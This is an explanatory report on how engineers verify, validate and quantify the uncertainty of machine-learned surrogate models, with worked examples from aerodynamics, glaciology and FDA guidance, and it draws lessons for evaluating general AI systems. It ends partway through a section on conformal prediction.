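# Verification and Validation of Learned Surrogates in Engineering, and What AI Evaluation Can Take from It

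## What is a learned surrogate, and what does it mean to verify and validate one?

A learned surrogate is a machine-learning model used in place of a slow simulation or an expensive experiment. Engineers run the simulation a few hundred or a few thousand times, fit a model to the inputs and outputs, and then use the model instead of running the simulation again. The model is much faster, but it is hard to know whether to trust it, because most of the designs and conditions engineers will use it for have never been simulated.

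Aircraft wings are a typical case. In *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model*, Kulkarni, Vemula and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on about 2,300 simulations of air flowing over variants of the Common Research Model, a public airliner shape from NASA. Each simulation used computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which divides the space around the wing into small cells, here about 30 million, and approximately solves the equations of fluid motion on that grid. The network predicts the pressure all over the wing's surface from only the wing's shape, the Mach number (flight speed relative to the speed of sound) and the angle of attack (the wing's tilt against the oncoming air). The network is the surrogate, and the simulation it imitates is the *reference model*. In other projects the reference model is a laboratory experiment. The outputs that someone's decision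 depends on, such as lift and drag, are the *quantities of interest*.

A single CFD run takes a manageable amount of computing time, but design work needs thousands of runs. Zafar (2026), in *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations*, lists shape optimisation, databases of aerodynamic loads and uncertainty studies as tasks where this time adds up. To build one public collection of wing simulations, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SuperWing*, ran 160 processor cores for over four months, or roughly 16 core-hours for each of the 28,856 flow solutions they kept. A trained surrogate runs much faster. The one in *DD-RNO* (2026) takes about 144 milliseconds per wing section, some 10,000 times faster than a conventional solver.

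The same surrogate shows why the quantity of interest should be named early. Its predicted flow fields were good, but when its developers computed drag from the predicted pressures in the usual way, the resulting ranking of wing sections had a correlation of only 0.25 with the true ranking. A learned integration step raised the correlation to 0.997. Without that step, the surrogate would have been of little use to a designer looking for a low-drag shape.

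### The main kinds of surrogate

Giacomini and Díez (2026), in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, treat all surrogates as one mathematical problem. Collect the adjustable inputs in a list μ and write x(μ) for the output of the reference model. A surrogate is a cheap function S, fitted to a finite number of known pairs (μᵢ, xᵢ), such that

S(μ) ≈ x(μ).

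What varies is the form of S and the measure of mismatch that the fit makes small.

In a polynomial expansion, the surrogate S is a weighted sum of polynomials. Polynomial chaos, one version of this, uses polynomials matched to the probability distribution of the inputs, which makes it popular for uncertainty studies. A Gaussian process, also called Kriging, treats the output at every input as a normally distributed random variable, correlated with the outputs at nearby inputs. Each prediction therefore comes with a variance, which is small near the data and larger away from them. Gaussian processes suit problems with few inputs and little data, but become hard to use on large datasets.

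Neural networks, by contrast, can handle an input as large as a whole wing surface but need many examples. A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, such as the shape of a boundary to the flow around it, rather than one fixed list of numbers to another. Physics-informed networks are trained with a penalty on the *residual*, the amount by which a proposed solution fails to satisfy the governing equation. Some need no simulation data.

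### Verification, validation and calibration

The vocabulary for judging such models comes from conventional simulation. In *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), verification means assessing a numerical solution against the exact solution of the mathematical model. Validation means assessing the simulation's result against measurements of the real system. Machine Design's *Standardizing Computational Models* (2023) describes the difference as solving the equations correctly versus solving the correct equations, and gives the example of an engineer who models a wing as a tapered beam fixed at one end. To verify the code, the engineer compares its output with exact solutions for such beams, then estimates the error from dividing the beam into finite pieces. To validate the model, the engineer compares its result with experimental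 data, because the beam may represent the wing poorly even if the code has no errors.

Verification here means showing that a model computes what it was specified to compute. This is slightly broader than checking that equations are solved correctly, because a neural network fitted to simulations does not solve any equations. A surrogate is usually specified to reproduce the reference model, so comparing it with new simulator runs is verification, though many people would call it validation.

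Scoring a surrogate on test data, as commonly practised, is also rather weak verification. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, point out that a developer of conventional code can refine the mesh and check that the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts. Most neural networks have no known rate, and their error often stops falling as the data and the network grow. A single test score therefore can't show whether the result was luck. Jakeman and colleagues recommend repeating the training with different data samples and random seeds, and reporting how much the error varies.

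Validating a surrogate, like validating any model, means showing that it matches the real system closely enough for a stated use. A 5% error in drag might be harmless when a team is sorting early sketches but unacceptable when it is promising fuel consumption to a customer. Engineers call the stated question, decision and conditions the *context of use*, and they judge a model's credibility only relative to that context.

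Calibration is easy to confuse with training. Jakeman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a glacier in Greenland. Researchers first train a network on simulations, so that it maps the ice's thickness and the friction beneath it to the ice's velocity. Nobody can measure the friction directly. So the researchers hold the network's weights fixed and search for the friction values that best reproduce the velocities observed on the real glacier. That search is calibration: it adjusts the model's unknown inputs to fit one particular system. Having spent the velocity measurements on it, the researchers need other measurements for validation. (Statisticians also call a forecast "calibrated" when its stated probabilities match how often things happen, which is a separate idea.)

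Uncertainty quantification, finally, is the estimation of how far off a result may be once all the sources of error have had their effect.

### Two gaps between a surrogate and the world

Write S for the surrogate's output, R for the reference model's and T for the true value in the real system. Then

S − T = (S − R) + (R − T).

A surrogate's total error is the gap between the surrogate and its reference model plus the gap between that model and reality. Suppose a wing's true drag is 300 counts (one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001) and the simulator gives 270, which is 10% too low. A surrogate within 1% of the simulator gives between 267.3 and 272.7 counts, which is 9.1% to 10.9% below the true drag. Even a surrogate that matched the simulator exactly would be 10% too low. More simulator runs can confirm that the surrogate is within 1% of the simulator, but revealing the simulator's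 error requires a measurement, because every run contains that error.

Kulkarni and colleagues had this problem with their wing. Their network reached an R² above 0.99 against CFD for lift, drag and pitching moment. R² compares squared errors with the variance of the quantity across all cases, so 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the standard deviation. But the predictions diverged from wind-tunnel measurements of the pressure over the wing, made with pressure-sensitive paint, most of all around the suction peak and the shock wave. Part of the reason may be that the simulated wing was rigid, whereas a wind-tunnel model bends under load. Published measurements at Mach 0.85 show a deflection of about 25 millimetres at the tip and half a degree of twist.

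The team then froze the network and fitted a small correction to the paint data. At angles of attack left out of that fitting, the corrected predictions had a mean error of 2.3–2.7% of the measured pressure range. This is a good result for one wing shape at two Mach numbers and at angles between measured ones, but it is not yet evidence about other wings. The paint data also had to be aligned with the wing's surface, which changed the R² of a simple interpolation by 0.10 to 0.16. Engineers can compare a model only with a measurement of T, which has its own errors.

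Which gap is larger depends on the project. In *AeroZoo*, a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA, Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) divide each gap in two. The gap between simulator and reality includes the difference between the equations and reality, and the solver's error in solving those equations. The gap between surrogate and simulator includes the surrogate's error on familiar problems, and the additional error on unfamiliar ones. They measured everything except the difference between the equations and reality. Refining the solver's mesh changed the mean velocity by 1.4% of the inlet speed, while their best surrogate differed from the solver by 8.2% on problems like those in its training data. For a surrogate this broad, covering cars, aircraft, machine parts and ducts, imitating the solver is still the bottleneck. For the narrow wing surrogate, imitation was nearly solved and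 the simulator had become the weak point.

### Why a "validation set" does not validate

Machine-learning practitioners usually divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the network's size, and a test set for the final score. All three normally come from the same source. If that source is a simulator, even a perfect score on the validation set gives no information about R − T.

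The two senses of "validation" can appear in a single paper. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that "agreement with CFD does not constitute experimental validation", and in an appendix describe a 90/10 "train/validation split" of their CFD runs. Both usages are correct in their own field. Jakeman and colleagues make the same distinction for cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting a model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Cross-validation estimates accuracy on data that resemble the training data.

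This confusion affects practice. A digital twin is a model of a particular machine or building that engineers keep up to date with sensor data. According to *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), in much of the literature on these twins, developers validate a surrogate on a held-out dataset, then deploy it with no explicit way of checking whether it remains accurate.

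### Kinds of uncertainty, and kinds of new condition

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. If nobody has simulated wings with a certain sweep, the surrogate's uncertainty about them is epistemic. Uncertainty about the next gust of wind is aleatoric, at least for anyone who has to predict the gust from the wing's shape and speed.

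More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it is the right kind of data. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) distinguishes the surrogate's approximation error from "model discrepancy", the mismatch between the simulator's assumptions and the phenomenon. Both are epistemic, but more simulator runs can reduce only the approximation error.

Missing information can also look like random noise. Air flows differently around the same car on an open road, inside a tunnel or beside a second inlet. If a network receives no information about the enclosure, the same input has several correct outputs. When Sharpe and colleagues gave one network the missing boundary conditions, its mean velocity error fell from 89.8% to 15.2% of the inlet speed. Training on more examples without that information would not have removed the ambiguity.

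A surrogate interpolates when it predicts between conditions in its data and extrapolates when it predicts beyond them. The SuperWing simulations cover Mach numbers from 0.75 to 0.90 and angles of attack from 2° to 12°, so a prediction at Mach 0.80 and 6° is interpolation in those two variables, while a prediction at Mach 0.95 is extrapolation. All the simulations use a Reynolds number of 20 million, which depends on the wing's size and speed and the air's viscosity. A surrogate trained on them with only shape, Mach number and angle as inputs would predict the same pressures for a small drone's wing as for an airliner's wing of identical shape at the same Mach number and angle, and nothing in its output would indicate a problem.

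Conditions are *out of distribution* when they differ from the training or test data in a way that may affect accuracy. The *domain of validity* is the set of conditions in which there is evidence that the model is accurate enough. Both are hard to judge by eye. Sharpe and colleagues argue, plausibly, that holding out one more variant of a familiar car tests only interpolation. Yet leaving entire families of shapes out of training barely changed their best model's error, while leaving out types of enclosure or arrangements of inlets multiplied it by between 3.8 and 8.4.

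### The standards

Engineers have been writing these ideas into standards for two decades. ASME formed a committee on verification and validation in 2001, according to Machine Design, and published its first guide, for computational solid mechanics, in 2006. Standards for fluid dynamics and heat transfer (2009) and for medical devices (2018) followed. In 2021 the committee added uncertainty quantification to its name, which became VVUQ. Because industries still used the terms differently, the committee issued a common glossary, ASME's *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022). Systems engineers still attach other meanings to "verification" and "validation". A subcommittee on machine learning was meeting by November 2022, according to ASME's *Committee Meetings* page. Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory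 Commission, has presented a scheme for judging machine-learned models in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. ASME's March 2026 overview of VVUQ standards lists no standards from that subcommittee.

### From surrogates to general AI systems

A general AI system is one that people use for many tasks not listed in advance, such as a large language model or an agent built on one. To evaluate it, testers give it a set of tasks under chosen conditions, score what it does and report a summary, such as the share of software bugs it fixed or how often it complied with a dangerous request. But the people who read the summary mostly want to know how the system will behave after release, with other users, other tools and longer tasks. The US standards institute NIST has chosen "testing, evaluation, verification and validation" of AI as one of two topics for a pilot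 project on drafting standards, so the engineering terms are already in use in this field. It is less clear whether the engineering methods can be used too. A wing surrogate has a short list of inputs, a simulator to check it against and known physical laws that its output must obey, whereas a language model accepts any text, and for much of what it does there is no reference model or governing equation.

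Learned surrogates and general AI systems are both used in conditions that differ from those in which they were tested. Jakeman and colleagues quote an engineer's remark that the original point of building a model was to predict cases for which nobody could or would collect experimental data. Anyone who relies on a surrogate, or on the evaluation of a general AI system, therefore faces the same question of what tests in some conditions establish about behaviour in others.

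## How do engineers show that a surrogate is good enough for a stated use?

Engineers check the software on problems with known answers, compare the model with measurements of a real system, and then estimate how much larger the error could be in conditions nobody has measured. Jakeman and colleagues wrote 16 recommendations that adapt this procedure from conventional simulation to learned models. Their running example is a forecast of how much ice Greenland's Humboldt Glacier will lose by 2100.

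### Purpose and domains

The modellers begin by writing down what the model is for, because the purpose determines which errors matter. Someone studying how glaciers break up needs the thickness and velocity of the ice everywhere. Someone assessing the risk of sea-level rise may need only the mass of ice lost under each emissions scenario, which a much simpler surrogate might predict well enough. An engineer optimising a design needs accuracy mainly along the optimiser's path, but the derivatives must be accurate there too, because the optimiser uses them to choose its next step.

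The modellers then separate four domains, or sets of conditions, in which they will run the model.

| Domain | Conditions in the glacier example | Quantity predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Simple ice sheets with known solutions | The entire state of the ice |
| Calibration | The real glacier in a steady state | Surface velocity |
| Validation | The real glacier over the last decade | Speed at which the grounding line moves |
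| Application | The real glacier in a future climate | Change in mass by 2100 |

The grounding line is where the ice lifts off the bedrock and starts to float. From the first row to the last, the physics becomes more complicated and the data become scarcer, with no measurements for 2100. A surrogate trained only on recent conditions may do well in the first three rows but badly in the fourth.

### Verifying the code

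Nobody has an exact solution for the flow of a real glacier, so a programmer can't compare the code's output with one. In the method of manufactured solutions, the programmer instead chooses a solution first and then works out which problem it solves.

A simple example is the equation −u″(x) = f(x) for x between 0 and 1, with u equal to zero at both ends. The programmer chooses the solution u(x) = sin(πx), and substituting it into the equation gives f(x) = π² sin(πx). Given this f, the code should return sin(πx), apart from the error caused by using a grid. For an ice sheet, the programmer invents a smooth thickness and velocity, substitutes them into the flow equations, and adds the forcing needed to make the equations balance.

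What the programmer checks is how fast the error shrinks. A standard method replaces u″ with (u(x−h) − 2u(x) + u(x+h))/h², where h is the grid spacing. This method is second-order, which means that its error is proportional to h², so halving the spacing should cut the error about fourfold. For the problem above it does:

| Spacing h | Error at x = 0.5 | Previous error divided by this one |
|---|---|---|
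| 0.1 | 0.00827 | |
| 0.05 | 0.00206 | 4.01 |
| 0.025 | 0.00051 | 4.00 |

If a programming mistake had reduced the method to first order, each halving of the spacing would only have halved the error. The programmer would know to look for a bug, even if the plotted curve looked fine.

### Verifying the solution

For a realistic problem there is no exact answer to compare with, so engineers estimate the error from the differences between grids. Suppose a solver gives a drag of 112, 104 and 102 counts on a coarse, a medium and a fine grid, each with half the spacing of the one before. The changes are 8 and 2 counts, so the observed order is

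p = ln(8/2) / ln 2 = 2,

as it should be for a second-order method. If the pattern continues, further refinement will lower the drag by another 2/(2² − 1) = 0.67 counts, to about 101.3. This calculation is called Richardson extrapolation. Engineers often multiply the estimated error by a safety factor and report the result as the grid convergence index. With a factor of 1.25, the index here is 0.83 counts. (For some equations they can also bound the error from the residual.)

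Jakeman and colleagues suggest MISMIP, a set of shared test problems for ice-sheet models, for this step in the glacier example.

### What to do when there is no known convergence rate

Some surrogates, such as polynomial chaos expansions and Gaussian processes, can go through the same kind of test because they have enough theory behind them to predict how fast the error should fall. Most neural networks lack such theory. Developers also have no general rule for how much wider or deeper to make a network as the data grow, whereas refining a grid is straightforward. And because training can settle on a mediocre set of weights, a developer who sees the error level off can't easily tell whether the cause is a bug, a network that is too small or an unlucky training run.

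Jakeman and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the training with different data samples and random seeds and, where feasible, vary the size of the network and the amount of data. The trend in error is informative even without a theoretical convergence rate. Errors from random sampling typically fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so going from 500 simulations to 2,000 might cut an error of 4% to 2%. If the error falls only to 3.8%, the developer should probably change the network before running more simulations.

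They also propose a rough equivalent of a manufactured solution. The developer gives a network random weights, uses it to generate artificial data, and checks whether the training code can recover that network's predictions. A network of the same design can fit these data exactly, so a failure suggests a fault in the code or the training procedure.

These checks are weaker than a convergence test, where theory predicts in advance the result a second-order solver should produce. Repeated training only shows how consistent the network is. If every run makes the same mistake, the spread between runs will be small even though the predictions are wrong.

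### Calibration, validation and prediction

Once the surrogate is verified, the modellers can use it to calibrate the friction beneath the glacier. Jakeman and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods because they give a range of plausible friction values instead of a single best guess. The range matters because two friction maps that fit today's velocities about equally well could lead to different forecasts of ice loss by 2100.

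Validation comes next, on fresh data: the modellers check whether the calibrated model predicts how fast the grounding line has moved. If it does badly, they collect more data or change the model and try again. (Each new attempt makes the validation data a little less independent, because the modellers have now used them to choose a model.)

Passing this test isn't enough to accept the model, because the forecast for 2100 lies outside the validation domain. The modellers must therefore list every source of error and carry all of them through to the forecast, usually by drawing thousands of random combinations of these errors and running the surrogate on each. A learned model adds sampling error, from training on a finite dataset, and optimisation error, from training that stops short of the best weights. The variance from a Gaussian process covers only part of the total uncertainty.

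The hardest part to estimate is the error in the model's structure. Jakeman and colleagues say that reliable methods for estimating it in purely learned models still need significant research. So the procedure is weakest at its last step, which the decision depends on. The forecast's users also have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. They might, for example, require a precision of 1% of the mean for sea-level change.

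### One assessment from start to finish

Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, worked through most of these steps for the NACA 0012, a symmetric wing section that NASA offers as a standard test case for turbulence models. They simulated airflow past it at Mach 0.15, at Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million and angles of attack from −10° to 10°. Outside that range of angles, the flow starts to separate from the surface, and some simulations did not converge. They then trained a small neural network to predict the lift and drag coefficients from the Reynolds number and the angle of attack.

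To judge the network against wind-tunnel data from 1988, they used an ASME standard for validating fluid simulations. The comparison error is E = S − D, where S is the prediction and D the measured value. The standard combines the uncertainties in this comparison into one figure, to which Kirsch and colleagues added a term for the surrogate:

U_val = √(U_num² + U_input² + U_D² + U_surr²).

The error due to the model itself should then lie between E − U_val and E + U_val.

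They estimated the numerical error, U_num, by running the simulations on three grids, the finest with 3.84 million cells, and calculating the grid convergence index. The wind-tunnel report gave no detailed uncertainties, so for U_D they used the scatter between two repeated measurements, which was 2 counts of drag and 0.004 in lift. For U_surr, they trained the network 100 times, holding out different test points each time, and took the gap between the largest and the average prediction at each angle. This measure is crude because each angle had only three to seven predictions. They left out U_input, the uncertainty in the simulation's inputs, for lack of time and resources.

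The surrogate's error was below 20% of the measured value over most of the range. The main exceptions were lift predictions near 0°, where the lift is close to zero. The surrogate's error closely followed the simulation's, so most of it came from the simulation. At a Reynolds number of 4 million, which the simulations did not cover, the surrogate was about as accurate as at the other three.

Kirsch and colleagues also found that the error was generally larger than the uncertainty, and concluded that the model had a real bias that a user might correct. Leaving out input uncertainty makes this conclusion less secure. Suppose the comparison error is 15 counts, and the numerical, experimental and surrogate uncertainties are 3, 2 and 6. Then U_val is 7, and the model's error lies between 8 and 22 counts. But if the input uncertainty were 24 counts, U_val would be 25, and the model's error could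 be zero. Kirsch and colleagues acknowledge that input uncertainty could be significant, and the uncertainty they estimated was too small to cover most of the measurements.

They also did not tie the surrogate to a particular decision, so it is hard to say whether the 20% error, which they call "arguably manageable", is good enough. A follow-up by Kirsch, Rider and Fathi, *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, widened the range of conditions and compared the surrogate's performance near the edges of its training data with its performance further inside.

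### Choosing the simplest network that passes

*A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Singh, Farrell-Maupin and Faghihi, 2024) proposes an algorithm, OPAL-surrogate, for choosing between networks of different sizes. It looks for the simplest network that passes a test chosen in advance.

The developer first sorts the candidates into categories by complexity, for instance by number of layers. Within the simplest category, the algorithm picks the design M with the highest *evidence*, the probability of the training data averaged over all the weights θ that were plausible before training:

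p(data | M) = ∫ p(data | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ.

A very flexible network could produce many different datasets, so it gives any particular one a low probability. Needlessly complex networks therefore have lower evidence. The algorithm then removes connections as long as this raises the evidence, and tests the resulting network on data left out of training. If the network fails, the algorithm moves on to the next category.

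Singh and colleagues tried this on silica aerogel, a porous insulating material. They wanted to know the elastic energy stored in a loaded part 297.5 micrometres long, which took too much computation to simulate for many pore patterns. Their training samples were at most about 184 micrometres long. They held out two of the largest sizes and measured the discrepancy between the predicted and simulated distributions of a quantity based on that energy. The largest acceptable discrepancy was 45.

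| Layers in the category | Discrepancy at 179.4 μm | Discrepancy at 183.8 μm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 52.3 | 60.5 | Fail |
| 3–4 | 43.6 | 36.7 | Pass |
| 5–6 | 85.3 | 77.4 | Fail |
| 7–8 | 153.5 | 143.2 | Fail |

The algorithm stops at the second category, and Singh and colleagues ran the larger networks only to check that they were no better. The same categories passed and failed under a second measure of discrepancy. In another test, on 64 simulations of burning rocket fuel, the second category passed again, while the simpler and more complex ones failed.

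Whether a network passes depends heavily on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 61 instead of 45, the simplest network would have passed on this measure. The test also compares the network only with the simulator, not with real aerogel. Singh and colleagues call a network that passes "not invalid", which seems about right, since new data could still show that it is wrong.

They also estimate that the aerogel surrogate is credible only up to about 1.5 times the size of the training domain. The part they wanted to predict is 1.6 times as long as the largest training sample, so it appears to be slightly beyond that limit. The network's own uncertainty was some indication of this, since including it widened the 95% interval for the stored energy from 620 to 2,100 millijoules, around a mean of about 16,600.

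### Matching the evidence to the risk

To choose a sensible tolerance, an engineer has to consider what would happen if the model were wrong. ASME's 2018 standard for medical devices, V&V 40, makes this part of assessing physics-based models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the standard's main concepts to AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that use AI models to produce evidence about drugs.

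A company first states the question the model will help answer and the model's context of use. It then rates the model's risk, which depends on *model influence* (how much the model contributes to the decision compared with other evidence) and *decision consequence* (how serious a wrong decision would be). The company plans tests to match that risk, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

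FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of a mistake are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, a model inspects images of vials to check that they contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A mistake could again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium. For a high-risk model, FDA would expect stricter performance criteria and might ask for full details of the model and its data, while for some low-risk models it might ask for very little information.

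The vial example shows that a company can add an independent check to reduce the evidence it needs, without improving the model. This seems reasonable as long as the check would catch the model's mistakes. Measuring a few vials per batch would reveal a machine that underfills all of them, but could easily miss one that underfills one vial in a thousand. Both examples start from a single narrow question, which a general AI system usually lacks.

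The guidance is not binding, and FDA has been slow to finalise it. FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft in June 2026, although the agency's drug centre had handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. The commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left the agency, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported doubts about how quickly its AI plans would move. The drug centre's plans for 2026 include related guidance on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*.

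Risk determines how much evidence a model needs, but a team can still collect plenty of one kind and none of another. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, published its predictive capability maturity model in 2007 to expose such gaps. Assessors grade six elements separately, so a good match with experiment doesn't make up for unverified code. The elements are geometric fidelity, physics models, code verification, solution verification, validation and uncertainty quantification.

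Two of the six elements make little sense for a neural network, which may contain neither a geometry nor any equations. The airfoil team used a version adapted for machine learning, which they describe in their slides, *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction* (Kirsch, Fathi and Rider, 2024). This version replaces the element on geometry with one on whether the data represent the cases that matter, and the element on physics models with one on which physical behaviour the network has to preserve. The team also wrote a datasheet recording the sources and limitations of its training data.

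Kaizer objects that most frameworks of this kind rely on experience and expert judgement, so they may overlook types of error that nobody has seen before. Kaizer instead proposes starting from a set of axioms that any credible model must satisfy and checking whether there is enough evidence that each one holds. This approach covers only models that predict physical values.

### Comparing the surrogate with what it replaces

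A surrogate can pass all of these tests and still not be worth using if an ordinary solver would do the job with as little computation. In 2024 Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 76 papers that claimed a machine-learning method had outperformed standard solvers on fluid-flow equations. Jakeman and colleagues report that 79% of those papers, or about 60, used a weak baseline. For example, a developer might time a network against an outdated solver, or against a good one set to far higher accuracy than the network achieves. Of 232 abstracts that McGreivy and Hakim surveyed, 94.8% reported only positive results.

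Those figures describe the literature up to 2024. Since then, Jakeman and colleagues have recommended that developers compare surrogates with the best conventional methods and count all the resources used, including those used to generate the training data. Some newer work makes the comparison easier to judge. For instance, the AeroZoo benchmark gives the solver's grid error alongside the surrogate's error. Neither the recommendation nor the newer work shows how common weak baselines are today.

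Counting the computing time used to generate training data can change the result considerably. The SuperWing collection of 28,856 wing simulations took about 460,000 core-hours. A team that generated this much data for its own surrogate would save computing time only after the surrogate had replaced roughly another 29,000 simulations. If the team needed only 5,000, running the solver would take less computing time. SuperWing's developers published their data, which spreads the computing time over everyone who trains a model on them.

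## How is a surrogate's uncertainty estimated, and when do the estimates hold?

Engineers can estimate a surrogate's uncertainty with three methods that are more developed than the repeated training Kirsch and colleagues used for their airfoil. A Gaussian process calculates a variance from the distance to the training data, an ensemble measures how much several networks disagree, and conformal prediction uses the surrogate's errors on cases held back from training. Each method relies on an assumption that engineers can check only where they have data.

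### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a covariance function, or kernel, which sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. A common choice is the squared exponential,

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)).

Here σ² is the variance of the output before anyone has run the simulator. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

Suppose the simulator has given outputs y at n training inputs. Write K for the matrix of covariances between those inputs, and k\* for the list of covariances between them and a new input x\*. If the prior mean is zero, the standard formulas, which Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026) give in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, are

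mean = k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ k\*.

The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the known outputs. The predicted variance is the prior variance minus an amount that depends on how close the training inputs are to the point being predicted.

If σ² = 1 and the only training point is noise-free and a distance d from the prediction point, the predicted mean is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)) times the known output, and the predictive variance is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²).

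| Distance from the training point | Weight on the known output | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 ℓ | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| ℓ | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2 ℓ | 0.14 | 0.98 |

Two length scales from the training point, the prediction has nearly returned to the prior. This is sensible far from the data, provided ℓ and σ² are right.

The known outputs y don't appear in the variance formula, so an unexpected simulator result leaves the same stated variance at every other input as an expected one would, unless the engineer uses that result to re-estimate ℓ or σ².

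A wrong length scale can make the intervals much too narrow. If the true length scale is 1 but the engineer uses 2, then at distance 1 the weight on the known output is 0.88 and the stated variance is 0.22. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (Rivera, 2026) gives a formula for the real expected squared error under a wrong kernel. With one known point, it reduces to 1 + w² − 2wc, where w is the weight used and c is the true correlation. With w = 0.88 and c = 0.61, the result is 0.71, more than three times the stated variance. An interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time would contain it about 73% of the time. At distance 2 the real expected squared error is 1.20, which is worse than the 1 the engineer would get by ignoring the data and predicting zero.

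Rivera is mainly concerned with smoothness. The squared exponential kernel assumes an infinitely smooth function, which poorly describes the pressure across a shock wave, for example. When the real function is rougher than the kernel assumes, the stated variance is too small. Rivera corrects for this by leaving out some training points, dividing the squared error at each by the stated variance, and multiplying the variance at a new input by a local average of these ratios. In simulations, this brought coverage closer to the stated level, although it could make the intervals too wide when the kernel was right. Because the ratios come from training inputs, the correction probably helps least far from them.

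Estimating σ² from the data also gives some protection. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation of Deterministic Functions*, study noise-free data and a family of kernels that includes the widely used Matérn kernels. They prove that when engineers fit σ² by maximum likelihood, the process becomes overconfident only "slowly" at worst, however badly the assumed smoothness is wrong. A fully Bayesian analysis averages over all plausible values of ℓ and σ². Collins and colleagues say that this can improve the intervals, especially when there are few simulator runs. It also takes a lot of computation, because the work needed for each evaluation of the probability grows with the cube of the number of runs.

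### Ensembles

Neural networks have no such formula for their variance. In a deep ensemble, the developer trains several networks from different random starting weights and uses their average as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates*, count ten training runs for this method and compare it with two that need less computation. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction 10 to 1,000 times with a single trained network, switching off random parts of it each time. The Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around the trained weights, and developers often apply it only to the last layer to save computation.

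Most solvers return the same output for the same input, so Song and colleagues treat the uncertainty of these surrogates as almost entirely epistemic. The data leave many sets of weights plausible, and the hope is that their predictions differ more where the data are sparse.

As with repeated training in general, the networks can agree and still be wrong. Suppose five networks predict a wing's drag as 268, 269, 270, 271 and 272 counts, and the simulator would give 290. The standard deviation of the predictions is 1.6 counts, but their average is 20 counts too low. The error of network m is b + eₘ, where b is common to all the networks and eₘ is particular to that one. The spread between networks depends only on the eₘ. Adding more networks averages out the eₘ but leaves b unchanged.

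Different starting weights do little to stop networks trained on the same data from sharing errors, because the networks have the same gaps in their data, the same missing inputs, and usually the same architecture. If no wing in the training set had a strong shock wave, all five networks would probably predict a smooth pressure where a new wing has a shock.

*Object-Flow Machine Learning* (2026) describes a failure of ensemble uncertainty estimates in work on self-driving laboratories, where software chooses which experiments to run next. The ensemble's 95% intervals missed the true response at most of the candidate experiments. The ensemble's largest variance stayed small while its largest error stayed high. A Gaussian process had close to 95% coverage on the same task, but the test favoured it because the true functions were drawn from its own prior.

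Ensembles can also be too cautious. Chin (2026), in *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier*, tested intervals meant to cover 90% of cases on four problems in heat conduction, structural mechanics and fluid flow. Ensembles of three networks covered between 82% and 98%, and dropout between 82% and 100%. These were test cases of the same kind as the training data, where uncertainty estimates should be at their best. (Three networks is a small ensemble, and a larger one might have done better.)

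These methods can also fail to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026), Chin subtracted the dropout variance from the ensemble variance and called the remainder aleatoric, meaning that more data could not reduce it. The remainder was 32% of the total, but the training data came from a deterministic heat solver, which should have produced almost no noise. Both variances measure disagreement between networks, so their difference is a poor measure of randomness in the physical system.

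### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction can be added to any surrogate, including an ensemble or a Gaussian process. To obtain intervals with coverage 1 − α, an engineer follows four steps:

1. Train the surrogate f, keeping n calibration cases out of the training.
2. Compute the error sᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| for each calibration case.
3. Sort the errors and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
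4. For a new input x, report the interval f(x) ± q.

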